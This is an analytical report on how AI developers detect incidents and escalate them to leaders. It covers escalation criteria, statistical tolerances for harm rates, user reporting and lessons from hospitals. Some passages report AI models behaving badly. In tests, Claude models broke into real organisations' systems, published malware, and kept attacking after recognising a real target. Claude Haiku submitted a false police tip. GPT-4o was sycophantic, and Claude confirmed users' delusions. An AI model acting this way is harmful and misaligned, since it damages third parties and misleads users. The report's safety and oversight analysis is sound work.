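1. Did an AI system help cause the incident? If not, discard it.
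2. Is the system in scope? Some laws exclude military uses, for example.
3. Has a model given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, has someone taken a dangerous model's weights without confirmed containment, or has the developer lost the ability to stop a system? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does the incident share a cause with others? If so, assess them together.
5. Has any one kind of harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? If so, escalate.
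6. Do countries have to work together to contain the incident as it spreads? If so, escalate.
7. Will permanent harm affect other countries? If so, escalate.
8. Was it a near miss that exposes a weakness other developers may share? If so, send an alert. Otherwise, discard it.

The researchers tried the criteria on ten incidents and on variations of each.

*Results of the trial, simplified from Gomez and colleagues.*

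| Incident | Result | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on organisations in several countries | Escalate | One campaign, with AI's role well documented |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people without consent | Escalate | Thousands of users acting separately |
| Chatbots harmed users' mental health | Escalate | No single event |
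| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-written articles | Escalate | Several linked incidents |
| A Russian-linked network published propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Hard to reverse without retraining many models |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left its database exposed | Alert | Security researchers found it first |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Nobody had identified the operator or the model |
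| Police in India stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly didn't warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the shooting |

The criteria worked best on incidents with a clear beginning and a documented role for AI, such as the spying campaign. The near-miss question also worked well on the exposed database, which scored low on the severity scale because it caused little actual damage, even though an attacker could have taken over agents that had permission to spend money.

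Four of the five escalations were for harm that had built up from many small acts, which the severity scale nearly failed to capture. The scale measures deaths, money and damaged property well, but has no suitable category for distress, dependence or humiliation. The mental-health case reached level 3 in several categories but never level 4. It escalated only because chatbots operate in many countries. That won't change, so under these criteria the case would stay escalated permanently.

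The results also depend on who applies the criteria. Gomez and colleagues give two accounts of the Grok case. In one, the combined harm passed the severity threshold. In the other, the harm fell below the threshold, and the case escalated because it had crossed borders. They also propose that no field of use should be excluded, but they discard the military case because it is military.

### Four designs that miss incidents

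Gomez and colleagues compared the criteria with California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, and identified four features that cause escalation rules to miss incidents.

- The rule waits for confirmed harm, which a developer often can't see.
- The rule assesses each event alone, so a thousand small harms count as a thousand minor incidents.
- The threshold is a legal concept. The AI Act, for example, refers to "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", which no responder can test for in minutes.
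- The rule expects an event with a beginning and an end, so a standing condition never qualifies.

They trace these faults to missing groundwork, because a trigger needs a definition of what to count and data to count it with. Both are weak for psychological harm. Developers disagree about what counts as a case. They can see a user's conversations but not whether the user later went to hospital, and the doctors who treat the user cannot see the conversations. Developers' systems gave no signal of the influence campaign, which was found by intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors. An AI developer should therefore have someone who reads outside reports and can escalate them.

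Still, a company can start counting before its definitions are perfect, because a rough count made the same way every week is enough to show a change.

The study is a useful list of faults but weak evidence that the eight criteria work. Ten incidents is a small sample, the team chose some of them as edge cases, and the people who wrote the criteria also applied them. A stronger test would give the same cases to independent assessors, as Haustein and colleagues did with WHO's notification rules. The criteria also serve governments deciding whether to involve other countries, so a "discard" result doesn't mean a company's leaders can ignore the incident. OpenAI's executives would want to know that staff had closed an account over violent activity and were unsure whether to call the police.

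### How large the harm is

Published statistics on distressed chatbot users are easy to misread. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in a given week, about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15 percent may be unusually attached to the chatbot. Some users belong to more than one group, so adding the percentages would overcount them.

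Gomez and colleagues give 0.07 percent of users, or about 500,000 people, as the combined figure for psychosis, mania and suicidal thinking. This is too low because the 0.07 percent covers only psychosis and mania, while the rate for suicidal intent is 0.15 percent. With 800 million weekly users, those rates amount to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Depending on how much the two groups overlap, between 1.2 and 1.8 million people a week would show signs of at least one of these conditions.

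A company could also make the problem look seven times smaller by reporting the share of messages instead of the share of users, because the 0.07 percent of users corresponds to only 0.01 percent of messages.

These figures also measure distress among users, which the chatbot may not have caused. Any product with 800 million users will have many who are ill. A developer should therefore also measure how often its model responds badly to them. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory responses in difficult mental-health conversations by 65 percent. That could prevent a lot of harm even if the number of distressed users stayed the same. But responses are also hard to judge. The clinicians who rated them for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

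Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked more directly at what the model does. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 by their *disempowerment potential*. A conversation had this potential if it could leave someone with false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI.

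About 0.076 percent of conversations, or one in 1,300, had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In some, Claude told users that their theories about being followed were "CONFIRMED". 0.048 percent of all conversations showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and some users had ended relationships or confronted people as a result. The true figure is probably higher, because people rarely come back to tell a chatbot what happened next.

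The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual, and users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The researchers could not attribute it to any single cause. They published the analysis in January 2026, about seven months after the sharp rise.

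Customer satisfaction would have been a poor warning sign, because users gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

The Grok case grew much faster. In January 2026 users were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at the peak, and regulators in twelve jurisdictions opened investigations. An alert threshold on the hourly rate could have warned xAI's leaders the same day. But a single sexualised image of a child is enough to justify escalating, so companies should not wait for the rate to rise. Gomez and colleagues note that existing severity scales give the same score whether the victim is an adult or a child. Just Security argued that the global response failed even though the case was an easy one, since no country protects child sexual abuse material as free expression.

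### Adding up incidents with the same cause

When small incidents are distinct enough for staff to count, the simplest remedy is to group them by cause. DORA requires financial firms to add up incidents from a rolling six-month period that share a root cause, then compare the total with the usual thresholds.

The bank's 90-minute outage affected 90,000 clients and cost €95,000, just below every threshold. If the same fault causes a second outage of the same size in a critical service, the two outages add up to three hours of downtime and €190,000 in losses. These totals exceed the thresholds for duration and cost, so the bank has to report a major incident.

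Gomez and colleagues suggest three ways to group AI incidents, each with its own period:

- about 30 days for a shared technical cause, such as the same model or dataset
- about 60 days for a shared setting, such as companion chatbots made by different companies
- about 90 days for the same behaviour in different models, such as flattery

Without data from competitors, a developer can usually do only the technical grouping. The periods are also guesses. At OpenAI, the unexpected internet access in late May and the network-scanning alert on 27 June were about a month apart, so a 30-day window might have been slightly too short to connect them. DORA's six months seems safer for a company with few incidents to compare. Whichever period a company uses, its staff have to record minor incidents and their causes so that related ones can be counted together.

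### Setting a tolerance

A standing condition has no separate incidents to group. A developer can instead set a *tolerance*, a preset limit on how far a measured rate of harm may rise before leaders must be told.

Banks compare their fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when the losses go too far above it. They lose money to fraud every day, so an alarm that went off for any fraud would be useless. The Bank of England also requires firms to set an impact tolerance for each important service, which is the point at which disruption becomes intolerable. That rule is mainly about interruptions to a service, so fraud is the closer comparison, but in both cases firms decide how much is too much before they are under pressure.

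Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, call for agreed baselines for ongoing harms and a defined rate or size of change that triggers escalation. They don't propose figures, so a developer that wants to start now has to choose its own. It also needs a method for distinguishing a real rise from normal week-to-week variation.

### The cumulative-sum test

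A fixed limit has to be well above the normal range to avoid constant false alarms, so a small, lasting rise can stay below it for months. The cumulative-sum test catches such rises by adding up small excesses. Statisticians developed it for factories in the 1950s, and public health agencies use versions of it to detect outbreaks.

Each week, someone updates a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − baseline − k)

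Here x_t is this week's rate, S_{t−1} is last week's total, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm sounds when this week's total, S_t, exceeds a limit, h. The total can't fall below zero, so a run of good weeks can't offset a later rise.

Suppose a classifier normally flags 70 conversations per 100,000, close to the rate Anthropic found for severe reality distortion. The weekly figure has a standard deviation of 5, so it falls between 65 and 75 in about two weeks out of three. The company wants to notice if the underlying rate rises to 75. Common choices are half the rise for k (2.5) and five standard deviations for h (25). Each week, the company adds the new rate to last week's total and subtracts 72.5, which is the normal rate plus k.

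*Illustration only: the underlying rate rises from 70 to 75 at the start of week 3.*

| Week | Cases per 100,000 | Rate minus 72.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 71 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 77 | +4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 74 | +1.5 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 79 | +6.5 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 71 | −1.5 | 11.0 |
| 7 | 76 | +3.5 | 14.5 |
| 8 | 80 | +7.5 | 22.0 |
| 9 | 73 | +0.5 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 74 | +1.5 | 24.0 |
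| 11 | 77 | +4.5 | 28.5: alarm |

No single week looks alarming, because the highest reading is 80 and a fixed limit three standard deviations above the baseline would be 85. The total passes 25 in the ninth week after the rise.

*Illustration only: average number of weeks until an alarm, if weekly readings are independent and follow a bell curve.*

| Underlying rate | Cumulative sum, h = 25 | Fixed limit at 85 |
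|---|---|---|
| 70 (no rise, so the alarm is false) | About 930 | About 740 |
| 72.5 | 38 | 161 |
| 75 | 10 | 44 |
| 80 | 4 | 6 |
| 90 | 2 | 1.2 |

The cumulative sum detects a rise to 75 bad conversations per 100,000 an average of 34 weeks sooner than the fixed limit, with fewer false alarms. At 100 million conversations a day, a rise of 5 per 100,000 means 5,000 more bad conversations daily, or about 1.2 million over 34 weeks. The fixed limit is better for a large jump, so a developer should use both.

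If random sampling were the only source of variation, the test would require the company to classify about 280,000 conversations a week to keep the standard deviation at 5. A large developer could do this, since Anthropic's researchers covered 1.5 million from one week. A small company would have to accept slower alarms or look only for bigger changes.

### Problems with the baseline

The most serious objection is that the baseline may already be unacceptable. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 70 per 100,000 means 70,000 bad conversations, and the cumulative sum won't trigger an alarm as long as the rate doesn't rise. Leaders therefore have to decide separately whether the rate is acceptable, perhaps every quarter, and lower the tolerance as the model improves. Otherwise the rate could climb back to where it started without setting off an alarm.

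A company can also raise the baseline without noticing. Suppose it releases a model every two months, each release adds 4 cases per 100,000, and staff reset the baseline each time because the model is new. The test takes about 15 weeks on average to detect a rise of 4, so the reset will usually come first. After five releases, the rate is 90 per 100,000. A ceiling that stays fixed when the model changes would detect this rise, and changing the baseline should require a leader's written approval.

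A change in the users may set off an alarm, such as when students return in September or a news story prompts anxious people to try the chatbot. Staff can check for this by running the same set of difficult conversations through the old and new models. If the new model responds no worse, the users have probably changed. Staff can also compare rates within each topic, as Sharma and colleagues did. They found that personal topics had become more common, but the rate within high-risk topics had also risen, so the change in topics couldn't explain the whole increase.

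However, a change in users isn't a reason to close the matter. If more people in crisis are turning to a chatbot, its developer may need to do more for them even if the model is as good as before.

Classifiers also flag harmless conversations. Suppose 40 of the 70 flagged conversations are harmless. If real cases rise by a third, from 30 to 40, and the harmless ones stay at 40, the measured rate rises only from 70 to 80, or by a seventh. With steady errors like these, the test takes longer to detect a rise but still works. It is a bigger problem if the errors change, for instance when engineers replace the classifier with a newer model. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones for this sort of reason. Running both classifiers on the same conversations for a few weeks would show how much of any change in the measured rate comes from the new classifier.

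Finally, the developer decides how much harm to tolerate and earns money from the conversations it is measuring. Gomez and colleagues point out that companies already set baselines implicitly by continuing to operate at their current rates of harm. OpenAI counts users with signs of psychosis or mania, while Anthropic counts conversations that could distort beliefs, so nobody can tell which company has the bigger problem.

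A board committee could approve the number of distressed users the company is prepared to tolerate, after written advice from clinicians who don't work for the company. Publishing the number would also help, and it wouldn't make theft easier. A company would probably keep it secret to avoid embarrassment, which is a good reason to publish it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Rates help only with harms that someone has thought to measure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, too eager to please. The model flattered users, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

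Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the good test results and user response.

OpenAI responded fairly quickly after the release. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

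The weakness was in the decision to release. OpenAI had no agreed way to weigh the testers' unease, so favourable numbers were always likely to override it. Those numbers were also less independent of training than they looked. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, then relied partly on whether users liked the result. A model that had learned to please people would do well on that test whether or not it was good for them.

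OpenAI has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems based on qualitative signals, even when user tests look good. It also added tests for sycophancy. A specific rule would make the promise easier to keep. For example, if two testers independently describe the same concern, the release could wait a week while staff build a test for it. Delaying a personality change by a week does little harm compared with the harm it might prevent, so under the cost rule for single alerts, even a modest chance of a real problem justifies the delay.

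The testers look right in hindsight, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If every release makes at least one tester uneasy, giving each tester a veto would block nearly all releases, and managers would soon find a way around the rule.

### What user reports can add

Users and their families may notice and report harm that no classifier is designed to detect. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to analyse such reports as they arrive. The method compares a group's share of the reports with its share of all users. If teenagers are 10 percent of users but send 25 percent of the reports, they are over-represented by a factor of 2.5. The method flags a group when there is strong evidence that this factor exceeds a chosen limit.

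Anyone who checks the figures after every report will eventually see a misleading run of reports that arose by chance. One version of the method deals with this by treating the test as a bet. Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of users and the limit is twice that share, or 20 percent of reports. The analyst starts with an imaginary pot of one dollar. With one choice of stake, the pot grows by 40 percent whenever a report comes from the group and shrinks by 10 percent whenever it doesn't. If the group sends 20 percent of reports or fewer, the pot will tend to shrink. If it sends 40 percent, the pot grows by about 7 percent per report on average.

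With 29 groups and a 10 percent chance of ever flagging one wrongly, the alarm sounds when a group's pot reaches $290, which is 29 divided by 0.1. In this example that takes about 80 reports. (The real method adjusts the stake as it goes.)

Dai and colleagues replayed US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. With the limit at a factor of two, three versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34, 61 and 69 reports. The first flag came on 22 February 2021 and the last on 28 March, before studies confirmed that young men were the most affected. This is impressive, but the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis.

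*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes systems built to catch a particular harm quickly from looser ones that look for unexpected trends. A developer would want some of both. The looser kind would help with harms like flattery, which few people would have set up a reporting form for in early 2025.

The method depends on assumptions about who reports. If a group is at most 25 percent more likely than average to report a harm, and it is over-represented in the reports by a factor of 1.75, its real risk is at least 1.4 times the average. Reporting rates may differ much more among chatbot users. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had acted on a distorted belief still held it, and such people have no reason to complain. A reporting form should therefore also be open to relatives, teachers and doctors.

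Comparing groups also misses harm that rises equally for everyone, because each group's share of the reports stays the same. The developer can catch that by running a cumulative sum on the total number of reports per million users.

### Who hears about a slow rise

A standing condition needs several triggers, because each one has a different blind spot.

*Illustration only: triggers for a chatbot that sometimes reinforces delusions or produces abusive images. All the numbers are invented.*

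| Trigger | What it is meant to catch | Who must be told | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 120 cases per 100,000 conversations in one day | A sudden jump after a release | Safety lead, within 1 hour | Restore the previous model |
| Cumulative sum above 25 | A small, lasting rise | Safety lead, next working day | Change the model or add safeguards |
| Quarterly average above 80, whatever the baseline | Many small rises across releases | Chief executive and the board's safety committee, within a week | Delay the next release |
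| A group sends more than twice its share of reports | Harm concentrated in one group | Safety lead, within a week | Add protections for that group |
| One credible report of a death linked to the chatbot, or one sexual image of a child | Harm too grave to wait for a rate | Chief executive, at once | Switch off the feature |

If a cumulative sum took ten weeks to reach its limit, the alert can wait until working hours. But without an urgent deadline, the problem may stay on the agenda for months while people argue about the classifier. The safety lead could have two weeks to find out whether the model, the users or the measurement changed. If the answer is still unclear by then, the company should assume that the model got worse, and the chief executive should decide what to do.

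## Why warnings do not reach leaders even when rules exist

A developer can write good triggers and sensible tolerances, and its leaders may still hear nothing. In the case of the 40-gigabyte transfer, the plan could have failed in four ways. The alert might have gone to an inbox that nobody read at weekends. The responder might have decided the transfer was a backup. The responder might have suspected a theft but put off phoning the security lead at 2:10 a.m. Or the chief executive might have heard everything and decided to wait until Monday.

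It matters which of these happened, because a better trigger won't help if nobody reads the log, or if leaders already know.

### Nobody looks

Anthropic's Claude models broke into three real organisations' systems during hacking tests in environments that Irregular, an outside company, had built. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

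*Anthropic's evaluation incidents in 2026.*

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems. Anthropic doesn't find this until August |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic reports in July |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review its transcripts and stops all its hacking tests |
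| 24 July | Anthropic identifies the three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and starts contacting the three organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic tells the public |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident |

The incidents went unnoticed for up to three months even though there was plenty to notice, and staff found them in about a day once they looked. One model scanned roughly 9,000 targets. Another published malicious software on PyPI, a public site from which programmers install code, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic reports that PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. The two organisations that Anthropic initially managed to reach hadn't detected the intrusions either.

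Anthropic had monitoring, but it admitted in August that it had "missed" evaluations, especially those run with outside partners. Staff watched some high-risk tests in real time. Software reviewed a sample of the transcripts from most of the others afterwards.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The three incidents involved six runs. A random sample of 1 percent of transcripts would have about a 6 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a 10 percent sample would have about a 47 percent chance. Even if the sample included one, the reviewer would still have to recognise what had happened.

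#### What Congress asked

*Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, who welcomed the quick disclosure but was concerned that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring. Anthropic had already conceded that such monitoring would have helped expose the problem sooner.

US Representative Greg Casar led a letter of questions to Anthropic on 10 August and received a reply on 24 August. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and said it didn't fully answer most of the questions, including one about Anthropic's internal rules for when staff must escalate an incident to leaders. Casar also wrote that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

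That criticism is fair for the period before July, since the review began only after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic has since tested its new live monitors on the incidents and says they catch the behaviour reliably. However, Anthropic already knew what to look for, as OpenAI did in its replay.

Casar's most useful question was whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed odd network traffic before 23 July, and whose job it was to read the logs. If someone saw the traffic in May but didn't think it mattered, they misjudged it, and adding monitors would only partly fix that problem.

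A week after Casar's second letter, Anthropic answered some of the other points. It published the Mythos 5 transcript and the results of its follow-up experiments, and signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. The agreement allows METR to see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information with it. Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation, which had said that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It now thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

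#### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not from sending forms.

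The police website marked the tip as spam, and no detective received it. According to the police account in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, ended the automated process that had produced it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

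Anthropic learned of the tip 72 days after it was sent, and the notice followed nine days later. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, a Japanese report, helps to explain the delay. Anthropic's review began with hacking tests that were supposed to have no internet access, and only later covered tests in which models were meant to visit real websites. It was sensible to start with unapproved connections, but a model can also do harm through a connection it is allowed to use.

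The other nine days are harder to defend. ITmedia says Anthropic notified the police on 8 October, after finishing its technical checks. In July, three days after identifying hacks by its models, the company had started contacting the affected organisations. Phoning the police to say the tip was false, with details to follow, would have needed very little checking. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials now require AI companies to notify affected parties.

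A developer can reduce this kind of failure by listing every place where its models can act, including partners' test environments and ordinary browsing tasks, along with who reads the logs from each place and how soon. The list takes a few days to fill in. Leaders will not hear about problems in any place where no one is listed as reading the logs.

### Someone looks and dismisses the sign

People who see the evidence may still explain it away. OpenAI's responders appear to have done this on 27 June, and some of Anthropic's reviewers did it with flags that were correct. England's health service has figures on this kind of failure from a scheme it set up for patients whose doctors don't listen.

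Martha Mills, aged 13, developed sepsis in a London hospital in 2021 after a bicycle accident injured her pancreas. Her parents told staff several times that they were worried, but staff did not act, and she died. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier.

Under Martha's Rule, hospital staff must ask patients and families at least once a day how the patient is doing. Patients, relatives and staff can also phone for an urgent review by a different team if they think nobody is responding to a decline.

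NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) covers September 2024 to February 2026.

*Calls to Martha's Rule helplines. The figures for patients and families come from subtracting staff calls from the total.*

| Caller | Calls | Calls that helped identify acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital staff | 1,781 | 1,080 | 61% |
| Patients and families | 10,520 | 2,967 | 28% |
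| All | 12,301 | 4,047 | 33% |

After these calls, doctors changed the treatment of 2,310 patients and moved 524 of them to a higher level of care. Many other calls exposed lesser problems, such as delayed medicine or poor communication about going home.

The staff calls are the most relevant to an AI developer. Nurses and doctors could already raise concerns through their own team, but they bypassed it nearly 1,800 times, and they were right about the patient's decline in three out of five calls. This is good evidence for letting staff bypass the team in charge. Relatives were right less often, in more than one call in four, but that is still far above the threshold that the cost rule would set for a review that might save a life.

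The figures can't show how many lives the scheme saved. They come from the body that runs it, and there is no comparison group to show whether doctors would have spotted some of these patients an hour later anyway. An interim evaluation, which looked closely at only three hospitals, found that patients, families and staff felt the rule helped them be heard. This is encouraging but doesn't measure survival.

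#### Who knows that they may call

An open phone line need not bring many calls, though managers may fear it will. When seven NHS trusts piloted Martha's Rule in their emergency departments, people made 69 calls over several months, and the departments needed no extra clinical staff. NHS England's *NHS to expand 'life-saving' Martha's Rule to all A&Es* announced in September 2026 that every emergency department would have the scheme by March 2028. The scheme already covered 221 inpatient sites.

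Low awareness seems to be a bigger problem. In a survey of 2,047 people in September 2025, only 32 percent had heard of Martha's Rule, and people with more education were four times as likely to know about it. The evaluators also found barriers for patients who were isolated, had cognitive impairments or struggled with the language.

The people least likely to know an AI developer's number for reporting incidents include contractors, outside testers and new staff on the night shift. Irregular's engineers, for instance, were outside testers who were well placed to see strange traffic from their own environments. A developer should put the number in its contracts with these partners and on its public website, so that the owner of a hacked server can use it too.

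#### Alerts that bypass the team

The team running a test has two reasons to dismiss an alert about it. The team will lose results if the test stops, and it can always think of a harmless explanation because it designed the task. The alert should therefore go to the test team and a duty lead from another team at the same time. The test team can explain the activity, but only the duty lead can close the alert.

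An outsider knows less about the test and will sometimes stop it for no good reason. Asking the test team to point to a record within 15 minutes, as in the judgement trigger, would prevent many of these mistakes. No AI developer has published a comparison of tests with and without this arrangement, so the best evidence for it comes from the hospital staff who called another team.

### Someone recognises the sign and does not call

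Hospitals have also measured what happens when staff have written criteria and a number to call. A *medical emergency team*, usually from intensive care, comes to any patient on an ordinary ward who is getting worse. The first began work at Liverpool Hospital in Sydney in 1989.

*Rapid response systems*, a review, explains why hospitals wanted these systems. Nurses recorded signs of patients' decline but had neither the authority nor the training to act. They relied on junior doctors, who had little training in resuscitation and passed the problem up through the ranks, which could take hours or even days.

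#### The MERIT trial

*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) tested the idea in 23 Australian hospitals. The study collected data for two months, then randomly assigned 12 hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as before. The 12 hospitals spent four months preparing. Staff attended lectures, watched videos and learned the calling criteria, which the hospitals displayed on posters and attached to every identity badge. The study then compared the two groups' results over six months.

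*Results of the MERIT trial, per 1,000 admissions.*

| Measure | Hospitals with a new team | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to an emergency team | 8.7 | 3.1 |
| Cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care, combined | 5.31 | 5.86 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.31 | 1.64 |
| Unplanned admissions to intensive care | 4.19 | 4.68 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.06 | 1.18 |

Calls nearly tripled, but patients did not do measurably better. The differences in the last four rows are small enough to be due to chance. Both groups of hospitals had fewer cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths than before the trial, so something other than the new teams was probably helping.

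Staff also often failed to call the team, even though they all wore the written criteria for calling around their necks. They had called it for only 30 percent of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care.

Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult*, think the trial was most likely too small to detect a benefit. Its planners had calculated that 18 hospitals would be enough to detect a 30 percent reduction in bad outcomes. Because such outcomes were rarer and varied more between hospitals than expected, the trial would have needed more than 100. Chrysochoou and Gunn also point to the missed calls and the short preparation, after which each hospital had to maintain awareness on its own.

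The 30 percent figure needs careful interpretation because a nurse who doesn't call the new team may still get help. *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the plan for a later trial, reports that about 90 percent of MERIT patients who met the criteria were referred to intensive care staff, with or without a new team. Many staff seem to have used the route they already knew. The patient might lose little as a result, but nobody could rely on the scheme on a night when the familiar doctor was away.

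According to the same plan, more than half of the patients who urgently needed intensive care had not met the criteria. If staff called for 30 percent of those who had, the formal scheme reached fewer than 15 percent of the patients it was meant for. A developer that checks only whether staff followed its triggers would miss the cases the triggers don't cover, which here were the larger part of the failure.

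#### Later studies of emergency teams

Later studies suggest that staff can learn to call much more often. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* describes a hospital that prepared its staff for 12 months, compared with four in MERIT. Its surgical patients had 48.7 team calls per 1,000, 5.6 times the MERIT rate, and fewer of them died in the long term. This was a single hospital with different patients, so the longer preparation may not explain these results.

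A trigger that relies on judgement doesn't have to overwhelm the people who answer it, even when staff call often. *Designing a more efficient, effective and safe Medical Emergency Team (MET) service* reports that staff at another service made 144 calls per 1,000 admissions between 2012 and 2014. The daily average rose from 11 calls in the first year to 14.5 in the third. "Serious concern" was the only reason for the first call in 299 of 7,936 patients, or about 4 percent.

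#### Making the call easier

Letting anyone call for help directly removes the delay of passing a message up the ranks. *Long term effect of a medical emergency team on cardiac arrests* reports that any member of staff at the Austin Hospital in Melbourne can summon the medical emergency team. The MERIT study shows that introducing such a team and encouraging staff to use it can increase calls, but it doesn't show that more calls save lives.

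A promise not to blame people for unnecessary calls, like WHO's "no regrets" policy, takes little effort and should help as well. Anthropic says it follows a "blameless postmortem culture". But there is little measured evidence that such promises work. MERIT didn't test one, and the figures on Martha's Rule can't separate the promise's effect from that of the phone line.

Automatic calls also help here, because the responder no longer has to find the courage to phone the lead. The lead is already awake, so the responder's first task is to explain the alert.

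A model under test can also lack a way to stop. Anthropic says that in the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. A developer could give every agent a command that ends the run and alerts a person. This alone wouldn't be enough, because Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but that did not lead it to stop the attack.

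### Leaders know and do not act

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and then five children and an education assistant at a local school, before dying by suicide. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier.

CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it had investigated the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account over possible violent intentions and banned it in June 2025. Staff considered referring the account to the police, but the company decided not to. MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* quotes Canadian police confirming that OpenAI contacted them after the attack. OpenAI later found that the shooter had opened a second account.

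Accounts differ on who made the decision. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police. The Decoder's summary of that report says management decided against it, while the summary in Fortune (2026) says the employees did.

British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*, the complaint alleges that reviewers found a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities, but leaders refused. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) says the allegation that Altman and others overruled staff is based on accounts from whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal. No court has ruled on these allegations, and OpenAI had not yet responded to the complaint when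 Tom's Hardware reported on it.

If leaders did take the decision, the warning had gone as far as it could inside the company. No additional trigger would have helped.

#### The standard OpenAI used

OpenAI says the account didn't meet its threshold for a referral. The Decoder quotes that threshold as a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", while The Standard quotes the company as requiring a "credible or imminent plan". A credible plan with no date would meet only the second version, so staff applying the rule needed to know which version was in force.

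Imminence is also an awkward test for a decision that a company makes once, because a danger that isn't imminent may become so, and someone has to look again. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so staff could have been right in June that nothing was imminent. After closing the account, OpenAI also couldn't see what the user did next, at least until it found the user's second account.

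#### The case for a high threshold

There is a serious argument against reporting more people to the police. Suppose one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users describes violence in a way that worries a reviewer. That is 8,000 people a week, or about 416,000 a year if they are all different. If ten of them would go on to attack someone, reporting everyone would send the police to more than 40,000 harmless people for each attacker. (All these rates are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published real ones.)

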